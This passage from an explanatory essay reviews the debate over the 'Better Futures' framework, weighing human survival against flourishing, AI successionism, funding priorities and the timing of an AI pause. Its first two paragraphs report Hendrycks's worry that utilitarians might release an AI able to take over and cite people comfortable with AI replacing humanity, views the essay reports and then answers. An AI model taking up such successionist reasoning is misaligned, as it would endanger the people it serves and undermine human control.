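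Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of society. A utilitarian might regard this as a bad lock-in and release an AI that could take over, accepting some risk of extinction in return for a better future. Hendrycks points out that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life from Earth ("x-risk") from risks to humans in particular ("hx-risk"). Replacing humans with happy AI systems would be an enormous loss in terms of hx-risk but a negligible one in terms of x-risk.

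Hendrycks has better evidence that some people hold such views than that they would act on them. He cites AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, makes the broader accusation that most of the wider movement wants "posthumans" to replace our species, though it wants them to be transformed versions of ourselves.

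People who replied to Hendrycks online pointed out that a misaligned AI would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who would welcome happy successors has a strong reason to solve alignment first. A utilitarian might also want humans to stay in control because nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. *Better Futures* doesn't require utilitarianism, and MacAskill writes there that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on Surviving. These points answer the charge that caring about Flourishing means accepting extinction, but the two goals can still conflict. In MacAskill and Assadi's own example, people reject a world government that would have reduced the risk of extinction.

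A milder worry is that Flourishing will take money and researchers away from survival. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked whether funders should radically cut work on biological and nuclear risks. The model doesn't imply that they should. The next dollar could be better spent on Flourishing while existing work on pandemics remained well worth funding, and MacAskill and Trammell call existential risk extremely neglected. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, describes being persuaded by *Better Futures* to change priorities, but now works for Forethought, which published nearly all the arguments for the low estimate of Flourishing. More work by people outside Forethought would make that estimate easier to trust.

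Others would put survival first because people who survive can improve the future later. Flourishing already includes whatever later generations will do, so someone who trusts them to improve the future should start with a high estimate of it. If Flourishing is 90% and Surviving is 80%, the ratio falls to 0.44, and there is more to gain from improving the chance of survival. That trust is misplaced if lock-in comes before later generations can act.

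People who agree that Flourishing matters disagree about the same question of timing. One participant in the thread wanted to pause AI development immediately, to allow time to make AI systems better at moral reasoning before anyone relied on their advice. Another thought pausing two years later might be ten times as useful, because more capable AI could help with the work, but worried that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.
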